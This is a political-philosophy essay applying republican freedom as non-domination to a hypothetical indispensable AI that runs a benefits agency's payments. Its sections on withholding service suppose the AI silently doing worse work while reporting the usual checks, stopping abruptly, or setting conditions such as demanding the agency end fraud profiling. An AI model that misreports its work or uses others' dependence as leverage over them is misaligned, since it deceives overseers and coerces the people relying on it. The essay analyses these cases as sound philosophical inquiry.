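# Republican freedom and an indispensable AI's unused power to withhold service

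## Republican freedom and the case of an AI that institutions cannot do without

Republican freedom, or freedom as non-domination, is a conception of political liberty in which a person is free only if they are securely protected against anyone's power to interfere at will in their choices. The word "republican" refers to the political thought of ancient Rome and its later admirers in Italy, Holland, England and America, not to any modern party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the idea in political philosophy in the 1990s. Their followers, who call themselves neo-republicans, hold that power over someone can make that person unfree even if its holder never uses it.

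Some institutions may come to rely on an indispensable AI, one whose service they could not replace in time to keep performing their essential functions. The AI might be honest, mean well and serve everyone faithfully for years, but it could still withhold its service. If neo-republicans are right about unused power, the people who depend on it may be unfree before anything has gone wrong. Whether they are depends on what freedom consists in and what kind of power the ability to withhold service gives the AI or the company behind it.

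### Non-interference and non-domination

Most modern discussion of liberty starts from Isaiah Berlin's essay *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin described negative freedom as "not being interfered with by others", a phrase from the essay quoted in *A Third Concept of Liberty* (Skinner, 2002). On this view, the wider the area in which nobody interferes, the freer the person. Berlin pictured this as a set of open doors.

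Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, considers Berlin's account of freedom a clear advance on Thomas Hobbes's. Hobbes held that people lose their freedom only when something obstructs the option they actually prefer, so a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin avoids this result by requiring every door to be open, including doors the person doesn't want to use. Pettit objects that this requirement is not enough. If a doorkeeper can shut any of the open doors at will, people can go through the door they like only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control and holds that a choice subject to it is unfree.

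The model for the doorkeeper is the Roman slaveowner. Skinner recounts that the *Digest* of Roman law opens by dividing everyone into free people and slaves, and defining slavery as subjection, contrary to nature, to someone else's dominion. A free citizen is *sui iuris*, able to act in their own right, while a slave is *in potestate*, in the power of a master. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) draws the same contrast between the *liber*, the free person, and the *servus*, who depends on the will of a *dominus*.

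Both writers use the slave of a kindly master as their test case. Such a master may let the slave come and go, keep their earnings and speak their mind. It is hard to call the slave very unfree on Berlin's account, because nobody is interfering. On the republican account, the slave has no freedom at all, because the master can withdraw any of these permissions.

Skinner shows that people once used this argument in politics. In the English Parliament of 1628, critics of Charles I objected to imprisonment without cause shown, and more deeply to the royal prerogative that allowed it. If the king could take away property or liberty whenever he chose without doing an injustice, then subjects held those things by grace and not by right. In 1640 Henry Parker, writing against Ship Money, a levy that the king imposed without Parliament's consent, asked how people who could only "presume well of our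 Princes" differed from bondslaves. His question applies fairly directly to AI, since people who rely on an AI's good character are presuming well of it. In *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, a review of Skinner's recent history of the idea, Laborde writes that the understanding of liberty as "absence of restraint" displaced the republican one in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

In one of Pettit's modern examples, an employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but at election time lets the worker say anything. By republican standards, the worker has latitude of speech but not liberty of speech. Another example is Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who has legal and customary power over his wife, Nora. Even if he were entirely well disposed to her and regretted having that power, she would still depend on his staying that way. On this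 view, freedom has to survive a change of heart in the other party. Philosophers call this the robustness requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes it as perhaps the central insight of neo-republicanism.

Skinner and Pettit have differed on whether people must know they are dependent to be unfree. In the 2002 lecture, Skinner held that dependence restricts liberty only when the dependent person is aware of it. For Pettit, someone who learns only afterwards that another could have interfered with them was unfree all along. But he holds that the holder of the power must know of it, because an agent who is unaware of having the means to interfere is not strictly able to. In a later interview with Biały, in *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, Skinner seems to have moved closer to Pettit. There it is enough that a master could intervene,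 since everything the other person does is then in effect done by permission. The difference matters for AI because many people don't know which software decides or delivers what they receive, and on Skinner's earlier view their ignorance would count in favour of their being free.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the trouble with having a master is less the master's power than subordination, which means ranking as another person's inferior. Pettit replies that if subordination were the whole problem, Torvald's goodwill would be enough to solve it. The republican argument depends on even the kindest master being troubling. Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can be one another's superiors or inferiors, so an AI could not subordinate anyone, though the people who run it might. A reader who sides with Kolodny therefore has less reason to worry about a benevolent AI.

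### Pettit's definition and the eyeball test

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines domination as a capacity: one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other. His article from the previous year, as quoted in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), has "with impunity and at will" instead of "on an arbitrary basis". Under this definition, an agent can dominate another without ever interfering. Domination can also cover only part of a life, since the capacity need only extend to "certain choices". For example, an employer may control what a worker dares to say in public but not where the worker lives.

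Pettit defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as replacing it because, for anyone who cares about their job, speaking their mind freely is a different option from speaking their mind and being fired for it.

"Arbitrary" has been harder to define. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forced it to follow the interests and opinions of the person affected. The later wording refers to control instead of interests. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, summarizes this version as the view that people are free insofar as they are not subject to another agent's power of uncontrolled interference, meaning that others cannot interfere with them simply as they please. The 2026 paper warns that "arbitrary"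 is descriptive and means something like "unchecked" rather than "unreasonable", so a thoroughly reasonable agent can hold arbitrary power.

The rewording matters for a well-meaning AI. Pettit's 1997 formula required something to *force* the holder of power to follow the interests of the people it serves. It was easy to misread this as requiring only that the holder follow those interests, and so to conclude that a well-meaning AI's power is not arbitrary. The later formula avoids this misreading because its test is who controls the power, regardless of how well the holder treats people.

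Domination comes in degrees. According to Pettit, the degree can depend on how long the opportunity to interfere lasts, how severe the interference would be, what the interferer would lose by it, and how psychologically congenial the interferer would find it. A defender of benevolent AI could appeal to the last of these, because an AI might find the thought of abandoning people about as uncongenial as any agent could.

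For Pettit, exposure to another's power makes someone an unfree person only when that power extends to the basic liberties, the choices that a society treats as essential to living as an equal citizen. The 2026 paper's examples include communicating and associating with others, moving house, entering contracts and gaining access to material resources. Pettit adds that the state may need welfare laws as well as protective ones, so that people have the means to exercise these liberties and others cannot exploit their need.

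Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People have adequate protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from an imbalance in the power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have such a reason, not on how they feel, so someone with a real master fails it even if they defiantly refuse to cringe, and a timid person can pass it despite cringing before someone who has no power over them. The test does not require complete protection, since Pettit accepts that people may need none against trivial penalties and that social norms or the prospect of ostracism can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without law.

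Nobody can look a computer program in the eye, but we can ask the underlying question without that image: do the people who depend on the program, or on the company that runs it, have good reason to be careful about displeasing it?

### The benefits agency

Several writers have applied republican ideas to technology. In the interview with Biały, Skinner discusses companies that amass personal data. He argues that a company's promise never to use the data against anyone's interests misses the point, because the company can still use the data as it likes. Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media expose people to domination in both their private choices and their politics. Hamilton also reports an opposing argument from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who hold that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no wills, so government by algorithm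 could reduce domination under the right conditions. Even they would want citizens to have influence over whoever operates the algorithm, in case it merely transmits its creators' will.

These writers are mostly concerned with systems that watch, sort or influence people. Applying the republican argument to an AI that people need, and that might stop working for them, extends their work to a different problem. An invented case makes the extension easier to examine.

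Suppose a national benefits agency makes 2 million payments a month. One AI handles 1.9 million of them, from checking the claim to sending the money. The agency's remaining staff handle the other 100,000 and, if they dropped everything else, could handle at most 200,000. Switching suppliers would take nine months, and rebuilding a human workforce able to do the whole job would take three years. The AI is honest and benevolent, and it has never refused a payment.

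If the AI stopped tomorrow, the staff could cover one payment in ten, and 1.8 million payments a month would be missed. If the replacement supplier made no payments until the end of the nine months, the total would reach 16.2 million. For a claimant who lives on the money, one missed payment may mean being unable to pay the rent. Several may mean losing the home, the bus fare to an interview and the phone an employer would call back on. The AI is therefore indispensable to the agency, and many basic liberties depend on its work.

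The most obvious way for the AI to withhold its service is to stop altogether, but it could also refuse particular claims, let its work slow down or deteriorate, or set new conditions for continuing. Its maker (the company that trained it, sets its rules and controls access to it) could presumably do all of this too. In this case, no law, contract or rival system prevents either of them, and they keep the service going because they want to.

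By Berlin's standard the claimants have no complaint, because no one has interfered with them and the money arrives. They do less well on the eyeball test. If a claimants' association drafted a report critical of the maker, one of its members might suggest softening it because of who keeps the payments running, even though nobody had made a threat. The member would have a good reason to defer, and the reason would be just as good if the AI and its maker were incapable of taking offence but the claimants could neither know nor ensure this.

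### The argument in five premises

The republican case against this arrangement runs as follows.

1. Withdrawing a service on which people's basic liberties depend is interference in their choices.
2. The power to interfere at will is domination, even if its holder never uses it.
3. The holder's honesty and benevolence do not remove that power.
4. An agent holds the power, and holds it over people whom an agent can dominate.
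5. Those people cannot leave the arrangement at a cost they could bear.

Therefore the holder of the power dominates the people who depend on the service.

A defender of the argument would stress that the claimants' income depends on the AI's will, which they cannot check, and that a spotless record is only evidence of how the AI has acted so far. A doubter would stress that ceasing to help people is not the same as obstructing them, and that if every dependence on a reliable helper counts as domination, the word no longer identifies anything worth complaining about.

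Premise 2 is the neo-republican theory, and anyone content with Berlin's account will reject it. Strictly speaking, premise 3 adds nothing to premise 2, because on the neo-republican theory a master's kindness already makes no difference to whether his slaves are free. It is stated separately because benevolence is the first thing most people would cite in the AI's favour, and because an AI's benevolence might be more dependable than a slaveowner's. Robert Sparrow has argued that even a friendly AI would be a master, but that needs to be shown for an AI whose maker built in and tested its good character.

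Premise 4 needs closer examination because, on the standard republican view, only agents dominate, and the benefits agency could be dealing with an agent in the AI, its maker, or both. If the AI is merely a tool, the premise can still be true, but the dominating party is then the company. In that case the AI's honesty and benevolence are largely irrelevant, and what matters is the company's character, which the case doesn't describe. Pettit's requirement that the holder know of the power also applies here. A maker would almost certainly notice that a government agency cannot function without its product, but it is much less clear whether an AI processing one claim at a time has any grasp of its own position.

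Premise 5 depends on whose definition of domination one uses. Pettit's three-part definition doesn't include difficulty of leaving, whereas Frank Lovett's requires dependence, which he measures by how hard it is to leave. The figures on switching suppliers matter under either definition, because few people would think the claimants had a master if the agency could switch over a weekend.

The remaining premise, premise 1, may be the most open to objection of the five. Pettit's employer, who could dismiss a worker for speaking out, is the nearest parallel in these texts to an AI that could stop paying benefits, since dismissal also takes away something a person lives on. But the employer's power affects a particular choice by attaching a penalty to speaking out. An AI that stopped paying for no stated reason would attach no penalty to anything the claimants did, though it would still leave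 them poorer.

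## When withholding a service counts as interference

An AI that emptied a claimant's bank account would plainly interfere with the claimant's choices. It is less clear that an AI interferes when it stops paying money into the account. Under Premise 1, it does, at least where people's basic liberties depend on the money.

### Omissions and the pharmacist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a bicycle to illustrate Pettit's three forms of interference. Running over and destroying someone's bike removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bikes misrepresents the option. Pettit adds that an agent can remove an option without force, for example by controlling the agenda, and that misrepresentation includes manipulation as well as lying.

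In all of these cases somebody does something to the owner. If the tyre goes flat by itself and a neighbour declines to lend a pump, the owner still can't ride, but few people would say that the neighbour had interfered. Pettit can explain why, because he distinguishes being unable to take an option from being unfree to take it. Another agent's control makes a person unfree. Poverty or illness can leave a person unable to make a choice, and then the question of who controls that choice doesn't arise.

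It is hard to say whether an AI interferes with benefits claimants when it stops their payments. They were poor before the payments began and are poor again afterwards, so a defender of the AI could say that poverty limits their options and the AI has merely stopped relieving it. A critic could reply that the claimants had an income until an agent ended it. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019), an article critical of Pettit's treatment of the economy, illustrates the uncertainty with three examples of a flooded house. If a storm floods the house, nobody has interfered with the owner in a socially relevant way. If someone runs a hose into the basement, that person clearly has. If the house floods because the state never collected the taxes it needed to repair the levee, people disagree about whether that is interference, and it isn't obvious that any of them has the facts wrong. An AI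 that stops making payments resembles the levee case more than the hose case, since the harm comes from the loss of a protection.

Pettit counts some omissions as interference. Tom O'Shea's *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* quotes Pettit's example of a pharmacist who refuses, without good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. O'Shea explains that such omissions interfere "in context". O'Shea also counts intentional exploitation of medical need through price as interference, as when a company with a monopoly on a medicine raises its price massively because patients can't buy it anywhere else.

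Several features seem to matter. The patient's need is urgent, unlike that of someone buying sunscreen. Selling medicine is the pharmacist's job, so people rely on pharmacists and don't keep a stock of their own. Presumably there is no other pharmacy next door, or the refusal would be only a nuisance. The benefits AI fits this description fairly well. Claimants need the rent money by a certain date, processing claims is the AI's job, and the agency's staff could handle only one payment in ten.

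The words "without good reason" are more troublesome. Pettit wants a definition of freedom that doesn't depend on moral judgements, and he accepts that a hindrance can reduce someone's freedom even when it is morally right. If a refusal counts as interference only when the reasons for it are bad, the definition seems to depend on a moral judgement after all. He might answer that the customs of the trade settle what counts as a good reason for a pharmacist, much as local standards settle what counts as a good reason for fear in his eyeball test.

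A pharmacist who is free to refuse for bad reasons has the power to interfere, even if every refusal so far has been sound. A benevolent AI with the same freedom also has that power, even though it would presumably refuse only for good reasons.

On Pettit's view, interference is something an agent does knowingly. An outage that nobody chose or could have foreseen is therefore not interference and falls outside premise 1, even if it causes many people to miss their rent.

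### The power to help

Most refusals of help are unlike the pharmacist's. O'Shea's examples are hospital staff who decide which patients get priority for physical rehabilitation or a few more sessions of psychotherapy, and a friend who decides whether to drive someone with mobility problems. If there is no emergency and nobody is exploiting the person who needs help, a refusal only fails to provide a benefit, so the power to refuse is not a power to dominate on Pettit's definition.

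O'Shea calls the power to grant or deny a benefit "assistive power" and argues that it can create a similar dependence, although it is hard at first to see how the ability to make someone better off could make that person less free. O'Shea finds this more plausible when the benefit meets a basic need, the relationship is hard to leave and there are few alternatives. Illness often produces all of these conditions, since it makes people less able to look after themselves, cope with ending a relationship and find new support. A patient whose helper could leave at such a time has reason to do what the helper wants. O'Shea leaves open whether this is domination or only something with similar effects.

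In the benefits agency's case, then, the claimants' association could have a good reason to soften its critical report even if withdrawing the payments would not be interference. But in that case the five-premise argument would not yet have shown that anyone dominates the claimants, because premise 2 is about the power to interfere.

Frank Lovett's view would close that gap. According to O'Shea, Lovett holds that a power to make people's choices more burdensome matters no more to domination than a power to make them more rewarding. A huge retailer, for instance, may never threaten its suppliers and only offer to buy from them, but a supplier that sells it most of its output will probably redesign a product when the retailer asks. If Lovett is right, an AI that can grant or deny an essential service may dominate people whether or not a denial would count as interference.

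Pettit takes a narrower view of offers. If someone offers a reward for doing X and the other person can refuse it, that person can still do X without the reward, and can now also do X and take it. The offer removes no options, so it isn't interference. But an offer that a person cannot refuse reduces freedom just as a penalty does, however welcome it may be.

Michael Garnett, in *Coercion*, objects that Pettit's account of interference leaves out some victims. In one case, a buyer offers $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price, to someone in extreme poverty for which the buyer is not directly responsible. The seller can see no other source of income and accepts. Because the seller could have refused, Pettit has to say the buyer did not interfere, so he cannot count people exposed to such offers as dominated. Garnett thinks the offer is coercive because it brings the seller's will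 under the buyer's. Garnett suggests that republicans could recognize these victims if they defined interference as subjecting people to one's will instead of hindering their options.

Lovett's and Garnett's wider views make the republican case easier to establish against the AI, but also against almost everyone else. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* argues that even Pettit's own theory implies that markets leave the vast majority of people in the position of slaves, and treats this as a reason to doubt the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase "cheap domination" for the general problem of defining domination so broadly that it becomes an ordinary part of life. If every withdrawal of something useful were interference, premise 1 would apply to any café that might close. A republican who wants to use the premise against an indispensable AI needs a version that excludes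 such cases.

### Entitlements and expectations

Whether an AI makes people worse off by stopping its service depends on what their situation is compared with. Philosophers call this the baseline, and it also determines whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Suppose the AI says it will keep making payments only if the agency stops profiling claimants for fraud. This is a threat if the payments would otherwise have continued, and an offer if they would otherwise have ended.

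One answer sets the baseline at what people have a right to. Garnett gives the example of two more pharmacists who refuse to hand over an urgently needed medicine unless the patient pays $50. The first runs a private pharmacy, and $50 is a reasonable price that the patient can easily afford. The second works in a publicly funded pharmacy that must dispense the medicine free, and wants the $50 as a kickback. Both patients have little choice but to pay. Yet only the second pharmacist seems to do wrong, and only the second patient could justifiably demand the money back, because that patient already had a right to the medicine. Pettit quotes a similar idea from Kolodny, who says that interference means either invading someone's body or property or leaving their choices "worse than they are entitled to". Pettit regards this as not very different from his own view.

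In the benefits case, the claimants have a legal right against the state to be paid, but no legal right against the AI or its maker. The case includes no contract that would prevent either from stopping. If the AI stopped tomorrow, the state would break its obligations to the claimants, but the AI would break none, like a private pharmacist who closed the shop.

This is an awkward result for a republican, whose complaint is that no law restrains the AI or its maker. If legal rights set the baseline, then without such a law people have no right to the service, and withholding it does not count as interference. The same reasoning would excuse a Roman slaveowner who locked up his slaves, since Roman law gave them no right to come and go, and being locked up would leave them no worse off than the law entitled them to be. The baseline would have to be moral rights instead. But then the republican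 must first show that people have a moral right to a service they cannot do without, which is a large part of what was in dispute. Garnett notes a related worry that if coercion is defined by rights, it can no longer serve as a basic idea in moral theory.

Another of Garnett's cases suggests that rights are the wrong thing to look at. A and B are dating, and B is so much in love that life without A seems worthless. A, irritated by B's religion, threatens to leave unless B cuts ties with the religious community, and B complies. A has every right to end the relationship, but many people still feel that A coerced B. Garnett explains this by distinguishing two uses of the word "coercion". It can identify a wrong, in which case rights matter. It can also identify a way in which someone's life goes badly through being under another person's will. The republican complaint about kindly masters seems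 closer to the second use. An AI that threatened to leave would be in much the same position as A, with no duty to stay but a great deal of influence over what happens if it leaves.

The alternative is to set the baseline at what people had come to expect and arranged their lives around. Claimants may have signed leases because the money came every month, and the agency may have let its clerks go because the AI was doing their work. By that baseline, suddenly withdrawing the service makes both worse off, regardless of the contract's terms.

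Using people's expectations as the baseline for interference also has problems. If the AI had skipped one payment in ten from the beginning, claimants would have learned to expect that, so skipping a payment would not count as interference. Past kindness would raise the baseline, so a friend who had driven a disabled neighbour to work for years would interfere by stopping. O'Shea thinks it neither practicable nor desirable to make friends and family account for how much help they are willing to give.

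Counting only the reliance that the provider invited seems more defensible than using either legal rights or bare expectations as the baseline. This standard would cover a company that sells an agency a system to replace its clerks, because the company has encouraged the agency to do without them. It would usually spare the friend, who probably never encouraged the neighbour to depend on the lifts. It would also deal with some of the skipped payments, because a provider that had promised full service could not lower the baseline by delivering less. The standard extends the older arguments to AI, and it leaves a difficult judgement about how much encouragement is enough.

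### Five ways of withholding service

The table applies two of these baselines to the benefits agency. The column on reliance assumes that the maker encouraged the agency to depend on its AI.

| What the AI does | Interference, if legal rights set the baseline? | Interference, if invited reliance sets it? | Could an honest AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one task | No | Only if nobody else can do the task in time | Yes |
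| Stops altogether | No | Yes, if it stops suddenly and without good reason | Yes, unless it had said it would continue |
| Silently does worse work | Yes, because it misrepresents options | Yes | No |
| Sets new conditions | No, they are part of an offer | Yes, they are part of a threat | Yes, if it means them |
| Raises the price | No | Yes, if it exploits the agency's need | Yes |

When the AI refuses a single claim, a clerk can usually process it. If the agency's staff dropped their other work, the AI could refuse up to one in 19 of its payments without leaving anyone unpaid. If it refuses because the instruction was wrongful, it also has a good reason, which Pettit's pharmacist lacked.

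A complete stop is much more serious, but how serious depends on how much notice the AI gives. An AI that stopped overnight would leave most claimants unpaid within a month. If it kept working until the agency had switched suppliers, it would cause the agency great trouble but not necessarily any missed payments.

Suppose the AI silently starts doing worse work. It skims the supporting documents and rejects doubtful claims that it would once have approved, while reporting that it has made the usual checks. Some rejected claimants will wrongly believe they have no valid claim, and the agency will see no need to look for another supplier. The AI has misrepresented the options of both, whatever service it owed them, because the relevant comparison is between what it reported and the truth. An honest AI therefore could not do this, but it could still do worse work if it announced that it would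 check documents less carefully from now on.

Setting new conditions for service, unlike stopping without giving a reason, works like the threat of dismissal in Pettit's employer example. In the example above, the agency can keep profiling claimants for fraud only if it gives up the payments. Even if the AI is right that the profiling is unjust, it may still have interfered, since Pettit allows that a morally good hindrance can reduce freedom. Garnett points out that a threat can coerce someone even if it is a bluff, but people who suspect a bluff may risk ignoring it. An AI known for its honesty would not bluff, so its threats would probably work better than most.

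The maker is more likely than the AI to raise the price, although an AI could demand more computing power to carry on. Suppose the maker charges $1 a payment, then raises this to $10. The agency's monthly bill would rise from $1.9 million to $19 million, and the increase would total $153.9 million over the nine months it needs to switch suppliers. This would be hard on the agency but not exploitative if the maker's own costs had risen tenfold. If the maker had raised the price because the agency could not leave, it would be doing what O'Shea's medicine monopolist does. The claimants might notice nothing as long as the agency paid. Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of a collective body matters only because of its effect on individuals, so the complaint would depend on whether taxpayers bore the cost or claimants did, through benefit cuts.

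### When premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is true of only some withdrawals. Withdrawing a service is interference when the agent does it knowingly and without good reason, and the people affected need the service to exercise their basic liberties and cannot replace it in time. They must also have had a right to the service or have relied on it at the provider's invitation. Misleading people about the quality of the service is interference even if no one owed them the service, because it misrepresents their options. Unforeseeable outages, refusals of tasks that others can take on, and departures with enough notice are not interference.

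A sudden stop at the benefits agency would meet these conditions if the maker had encouraged the agency to cut its staff. The example leaves that open. If the maker had urged the agency to keep enough clerks, and the agency had cut too many anyway to save money, the claimants' complaint would be mainly against the agency. The AI would then hold assistive power over them, and a republican who still wanted to call this domination would need something like Lovett's wider view.

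## Why an unused power can still dominate

An AI that could stop benefit payments at will but never does leaves claimants with as much money as an AI that could not stop the payments. Yet according to premise 2, only the first AI dominates the claimants. Some critics object that a power its holder will almost certainly never use takes away hardly any freedom. Others object that everyone is subject to unused powers, so if such powers take away freedom, nobody has ever been free.

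### Freedom that survives a change of will

Neo-republicans base premise 2 on the robustness requirement. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, which defends the requirement, quotes Pettit's statement that freedom needs the "robust absence" of interference. This means that nobody would interfere even if people's wishes were different, including the wishes of those who have power over them. The philosopher Christian List has made the idea more exact. As Moen explains in *The Republican Dilemma* (2020), List treats every possible combination of people's preferences as a separate "socially possible world", and measures robustness by how many of these worlds leave a person's options open. The least demanding view requires non-interference only in the actual world, while the most demanding requires it in every possible world, which no society could achieve. Pettit requires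 protection in worlds close to the actual one, and admits that he cannot say in the abstract how many that is.

We can apply the requirement to the benefits agency by asking what would happen if the maker's directors wanted to stop the payments, while the law, the contracts and the number of clerks stayed the same. The payments would stop. If a law imposed ruinous penalties for stopping them, the directors might have the same wish but continue the payments.

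Pettit asks what would happen if the holder of a power changed its mind, not how likely that is, because he thinks theories that measure freedom by the probability of interference have a flaw similar to one in Hobbes's theory, which implies that a prisoner can become free by coming to enjoy prison. People at another's mercy can make interference less likely by flattering that person and keeping quiet, so a probability-based theory implies that they can gain freedom through flattery, which Pettit calls "absurd". The claimants' association could probably make a withdrawal less likely by softening every report it published about the maker, but it would be odd to say that this made the claimants freer.

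### The probability objection

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend what they call pure negative freedom, think Pettit has misjudged their view. They hold that a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else prevents it or would prevent it if the person tried. If a guard will lock the door as soon as a visitor walks towards it, the visitor is unfree to leave even while the door is open. They measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions the person could carry out together, and give a combination less weight the more likely someone is to prevent it.

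This measure accounts for flattery rather well. Moen recounts Kramer's story of a bully, Barry, who stops Ernest from eating an apple until Ernest grovels. Grovelling gets Ernest the apple but doesn't make him any freer, because he was always free to eat it after grovelling and still isn't free to eat it without grovelling first. Similarly, softening the report may keep the payments coming, but the claimants still can't count on being able to both publish the harsh version and pay the rent. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with Pettit that a claimant who has to watch what they say is less free.

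Moen compares the two theories across several kinds of case and finds that they usually give the same result. They do so when the powerful party would stop someone who tried to act, when it makes threats, and when it expects others to seek its favor. The results can differ when the powerful party is so unlikely to interfere that its power makes no difference to what anyone can do. One example is Kramer's gentle giant, which Simpson recounts in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). The giant has overwhelming strength but lives apart from other people, foraging and meditating. Kramer concludes that the giant dominates other people without making them any less free.

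An AI that would keep paying claimants no matter what they wrote about it is very like the giant. It differs in that it is part of their lives every month and could harm them just by stopping payment, whereas the giant would have to come out of the woods and attack someone. But if these differences don't make the AI any more likely to stop paying, Carter and Kramer have no reason to treat it differently.

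Goldwater points out that Carter and Kramer accept an awkward implication of their view, which is that being a slave does not in itself mean suffering interference, only some likelihood of it. The slave of a reliably kind master could then have more overall freedom than a very poor citizen. Slavery would still be wrong, but perhaps for another reason. Fabian Wendt, whose argument Moen discusses, thinks it is wrong because one person owns another. If Wendt is right, the comparison between the AI and the kindly master is much weaker, because nobody owns the claimants.

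Pettit replies in his 2026 paper that people under another's power have two separate grounds for concern. One is the probability that the power holder will interfere. The other is the power itself, which remains a concern however small that probability becomes. Carter and Kramer recognize only the first, so they would ask what is left to worry about once the chance of interference is practically zero.

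### A benevolent AI and a hostile supplier

Suppose the benefits agency can choose between two providers, either of which would become indispensable. One is a benevolent AI under no legal or other outside constraint, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of withholding its service. The other is a company that would gladly exploit the agency but has an enforceable legal duty to keep paying. It has a 1 in 100 chance each year of stopping illegally. Either stoppage would last the nine months it takes to switch suppliers and leave 16.2 million payments unmade.

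| | Benevolent AI, no constraint | Hostile supplier, legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of withdrawal in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of at least one withdrawal in ten years | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| Average missed payments per year | 1,620 | 162,000 |
| Can it stop without penalty? | Yes | No |

Carter and Kramer would say that claimants are freer with the AI, because the supplier is a hundred times more likely to leave them without rent money. The law could narrow the gap by getting payments restarted sooner, but a court would have to do so in less than three days to bring the supplier's average down to the AI's.

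A republican would rank them the other way round. Pettit requires only that nobody can interfere more or less as they please and with little penalty, not that interference be impossible. Keith Dowding has objected that even this standard may be impossible to meet, because criminals often escape punishment. Pettit answers that an occasional unpunished offence is "a contingent occurrence" and need not reveal a systematic weakness. A supplier that would normally face a heavy penalty for stopping does not dominate the claimants, even though it may occasionally stop. Pettit also wants stronger protection against more serious kinds of interference, so he might well find a 1 in 100 chance too high when people's homes are at stake, and ask for a tougher law. The AI would still rank second, because nothing outside its own will keeps it working.

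The probability ranking is the better guide to danger. An agency with a limited emergency budget should first prepare for the supplier's departure, and a claimant who cares only about paying the rent should prefer the AI. The republican ranking is better at identifying who is in charge. The agency can take the supplier to court if it stops, and the supplier knows this whenever it is tempted to, whereas if the AI stops, the agency can appeal only to the AI and perhaps its maker. The estimated probability that the supplier will stop already includes the effect of its hostility, while the probability for the AI would rise towards certainty if the AI became equally hostile.

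Carter and Kramer have a good answer to that last point. A figure of 1 in 10,000 already includes the chance that the AI will turn hostile, so adding that chance again would count it twice. A republican therefore has to say that being at someone's discretion is bad in itself, not merely because it is risky. Premise 2 depends on that conviction, and we can't tell whether it is right by estimating the risk.

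Annual averages can mislead, however. Suppose the AI would consider stopping only if claimants did something it strongly opposed, that they do so in one year out of a thousand, and that it would then stop one time in ten. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but claimants who are considering the act face a chance of 1 in 10, which is worse than the supplier's. If they rarely do it because they fear the consequences, their fear helps keep the average low. Unlike the annual average, Carter and Kramer's measure would reflect this, because it takes into account what each course of action would lead to.

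It would also be hard to confirm that the yearly chance of withdrawal was no higher than 1 in 10,000. From experience alone, an observer would need about 30,000 years of service without a withdrawal to be 95 per cent confident of this. Watching 30,000 independent systems for one year would give the same confidence, but copies of a single AI are not independent. A penalty clause is easier to inspect, though someone still has to judge whether the courts will enforce it.

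### If anyone could gang up on anyone

Even readers who think unused power matters may worry that there is too much of it. Dowding observes that every person always faces some group of others who could stop them from doing something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the coalition problem. The students in a lecture hall, for example, could throw out the professor if they all chose to. Pettit and List tried to solve the problem by saying that a group dominates only if it is an agent, with shared beliefs and intentions and enough organization to act on them, a condition most lecture audiences don't meet.

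Simpson thinks this is too quick. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. In the first version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to help, so the slave is plainly at the mercy of those two. In the second version, all three are benevolent, and Simpson uses Pettit's own reasons to argue that the slave is still dominated. It still makes sense for the slave to ingratiate himself with the masters, and only their own goodwill holds them back.

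Simpson's real-life example is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who takes water from a well that the upper castes also use. If an angry Brahmin looks for others to join in an attack, the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders refusing. If all the villagers have come to reject caste, he can draw water without fear. But only their convictions have changed, and Pettit holds that another person's convictions can't make anyone free. Since any crowd of neighbours could join in such an attack, everybody is dominated, including "kings, presidents and generals".

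Simpson's main argument is that Pettit needs to accept that people can have power as a group before they join forces. Republicans rely on citizens to keep the state from becoming a master itself, by protest and in the last resort by revolution. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, and the citizens as a whole are not an organized agent. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers who could form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble. They have the power to rescue the swimmer even before they link hands. If citizens lack this sort of power, the state dominates them all, but if they have it over the state, they also have it over each of their fellow citizens.

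Simpson concludes that republicans should stop insisting on external control and accept that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. That conclusion would help the case for a benevolent AI, because if a neighbour's conscience can protect people well enough, an AI's good character might too.

Kolodny, whose own complaint is about social inferiority, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He describes republicans as "possibilists", who object to the mere existence of some imaginable world in which another agent treats them badly. Republicans also hold that any will can dominate, whether it belongs to a person, a company or an artificial body. Kolodny argues that combining these two beliefs makes domination inescapable, since one can always imagine other wills combining against somebody.

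### Possible for someone, or merely possible

In his reply to Kolodny, Pettit distinguishes two kinds of possibility. Interference is *possible for* an agent that exists now and could interfere if it wanted to. It may also be *possible that* an agent with such a power will come into existence, or that an existing agent will acquire the power. Pettit counts only the first as domination and treats the second as a risk of domination, which deserves as much concern as its probability warrants. He therefore uses probability only to judge powers that nobody has yet.

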